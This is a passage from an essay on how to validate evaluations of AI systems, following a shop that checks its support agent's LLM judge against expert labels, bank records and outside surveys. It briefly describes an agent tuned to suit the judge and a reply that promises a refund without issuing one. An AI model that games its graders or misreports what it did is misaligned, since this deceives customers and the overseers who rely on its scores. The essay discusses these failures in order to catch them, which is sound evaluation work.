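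Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better instrument, then use the instrument to correct the standard. For example, people first judged heat by touch. They trusted the early instruments because these roughly matched what they felt, and later used the instruments to show that touch can mislead. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses while looking through those same glasses.

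One of his examples shows why this circle can work. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. The vessel had to start at the same temperature as the mixture, which was what Fahrenheit was trying to find. Suppose the correct answer is 60°C and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at a guess of 50°C, the mixture settles at 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59°C. Starting the vessel at 59°C in the next trial gives 59.9°C, and the trial after that gives 59.99°C.

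The error shrinks tenfold each time because nine-tenths of each result comes from the liquids and only one-tenth from the previous guess. The shop can improve its rubric and judge in a similar way. Experts write a rubric, the judge applies it to thousands of replies, and the experts review the surprising verdicts and fix either the rubric or the judge. This corrects mistakes only if the experts assess each reply afresh, using the policy and the order data. If they see the judge's verdict first and accept it, each round depends entirely on the last, and the original error doesn't shrink.

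Philosophers disagree about what such a process finds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* says that, in Chang's approach, theory and instruments become more coherent together, so the circularity does no harm. Isaac, in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that successful measurement also gives true, if limited, knowledge of stable "fixed points" in the world. The 60°C mixture has such a fixed point, but the meaning of a good apology may not. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* contrasts temperature, whose meaning people can standardise, with quality of life, whose meaning they can't. Criteria drift, in which people's standards change as they grade, suggests that some of the shop's criteria are more like quality of life. Repeated revision may keep the rubric useful for those criteria without ever producing a final version.

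### Stopping when the decision is safe

A team can also stop checking when no plausible result of another check would change its decision. Suppose the shop's judge scores Version B of the agent 6 points higher than Version A. Expert labels on replies from both versions suggest that the judge's bias towards B is at most 3 points, so B should still be at least 3 points better. A would be the right choice only if the experts were also biased towards B, by more than 3 points. If they graded without knowing which version produced each reply, the shop may reasonably consider such a bias unlikely and release B.

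Dell and Rambachan call the size of error that would overturn a conclusion its breakdown value. Asking whether a check is valid has no obvious end, but evaluators can instead ask whether the check could be wrong by that much. The answer depends on the decision. The same judge and labels would not be enough to choose between two versions that are 2 points apart, or to decide whether the agent should handle fraud accusations.

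Estimates of how wrong a check could be may also be wrong. If the shop has never thought about customers who telephone instead of writing again, its 3-point limit won't allow for them. This way of stopping is safest when the remaining worries are about the size of known errors, and when the shop can easily reverse the decision if an unknown error turns up.

### Systems built to suit the evaluation

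Checking evaluations may be harder than checking thermometers was, because developers build AI systems to do well on evaluations, whereas water boils at the same temperature whichever thermometer people adopt. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that this changes the thing being measured. When a benchmark becomes the accepted sign of an ability, developers select systems that suit it, and people gradually come to understand the ability as whatever the benchmark tests.

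Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Goodhart's law assumes a stable target, so a team could in principle notice that the measure no longer tracks it, but in the trap the target changes too. Suppose the shop rewards developers when customers don't write again within seven days, and the developers respond by making the agent harder to reach. If managers then begin to define good support as few repeat contacts, every report will show that support is improving, and nobody will have a separate idea of good support to compare with the score.

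This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to end the regress through coherence. Agreement among thermometers was informative because the thermometers couldn't change the temperature, but agreement among evaluations may grow because developers, evaluators and managers have all adopted the same narrow idea. Alternately improving the standard and the instrument could then make that idea more precise without making it better.

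Kalaitzidis's remedy is to work out what an ability requires before choosing a test for it. A benchmark is inadequate if a system can pass it without the relevant mechanism. Kalaitzidis applies this to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that keeps learning on its own after deployment. They suggest measuring how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both measures without learning from feedback in the way they describe. A better test would be to cut off the feedback and check whether the system stops adapting.

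The argument identifies a real danger, but there is little evidence of how common it is. The paper audits one proposal and doesn't measure how any benchmark has changed people's idea of an ability. Kalaitzidis says the method should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as the method's own tests, but doesn't run that comparison.

The objection is also stronger for some targets than others. "Autonomous learning" has no agreed definition, so a popular benchmark can easily become the definition. But whether a parcel arrived doesn't depend on how the shop defines good support. The shop also doesn't usually need to know what mechanism produced a correct refund. The mechanism matters mainly as a clue to how the agent will handle new kinds of requests.

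### Comparing people and AI with the same criteria

Dell and Rambachan propose a different way to keep the validation target fixed. They argue that validation should compare both human and AI judgements with explicit, written criteria, and doesn't have to favour fallible humans over fallible AI. The evidence may come from human labels, scientific instruments, administrative records or theory. Human labels are useful because other people can check how the labellers applied the criteria.

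This handles the out-of-date refund policy well. The shop can settle each disagreement by checking the current rule and the order date, without deciding whether people or models are more trustworthy in general.

Written criteria also make the trap easier to notice. If managers want "good support" to mean fewer repeat contacts, someone has to change the text, and others can object or regrade old replies under both versions. But the shop can still write a bad criterion and apply it perfectly. Dell and Rambachan accept that a criterion may capture the underlying concept poorly, and leave improving it to theory, expertise and debate. They also warn that labels can't correct arbitrary errors in an AI's output if the labels contain arbitrary errors too.

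Their examples include newspaper articles that a model sorts by whether they discuss economic policy uncertainty. The journalists weren't writing to suit the model, whereas developers adjust support agents to suit the judge. The shop therefore can't assume that the judge's error rate will hold after a release, and has to keep drawing new random samples and checking them against the criteria.

### Different causes of error and outside control

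In practice, the shop can judge a proposed check by what would make it wrong and who can influence the result.

| Check | A likely cause of error | Who can influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | It prefers a certain style of writing | The AI team |
| Support experts | They apply an old policy | The support desk |
| Seven-day record | Customers give up or telephone instead | The AI team, through the agent's behaviour |
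| Bank's record of refunds | It covers only refunds | Mostly the bank |
| Telephone survey by an outside firm | Some customers don't answer | Mostly the firm and the customers |

A second LLM judge would add little to this list because it would probably share the first one's errors. The bank's record adds more, although it doesn't measure tone. A fluent reply that promises a refund without issuing one will fool an LLM judge and perhaps an expert, but the bank's record will show no refund. The survey covers a wider range of problems and can include people who never wrote back.

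In the most convincing test, the shop would write down a forecast before the release. Suppose its judge's scores imply that Version B will solve the problems of 6% more customers. The shop assigns customers at random to the two versions, and the outside firm, without knowing which version each customer had, asks a random sample from each group whether their problem was solved. With 1,600 answers per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. If the survey shows a gain of around 6 points and the bank's records show that more of the promised refunds arrived, any remaining fault would have to skew the judge's scores, the customers' answers and the bank's records in the same direction. If the survey shows no gain, the shop has good reason to stop using the judge for such decisions until it finds out why.

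The shop would have to repeat the test from time to time, because its developers will keep adjusting the agent to get higher scores from the judge. It can run the test as part of the same randomized audits that detect when a score no longer predicts live results. To keep the audits useful, the shop should not let the AI team choose which releases to audit or tune the agent using the survey answers.
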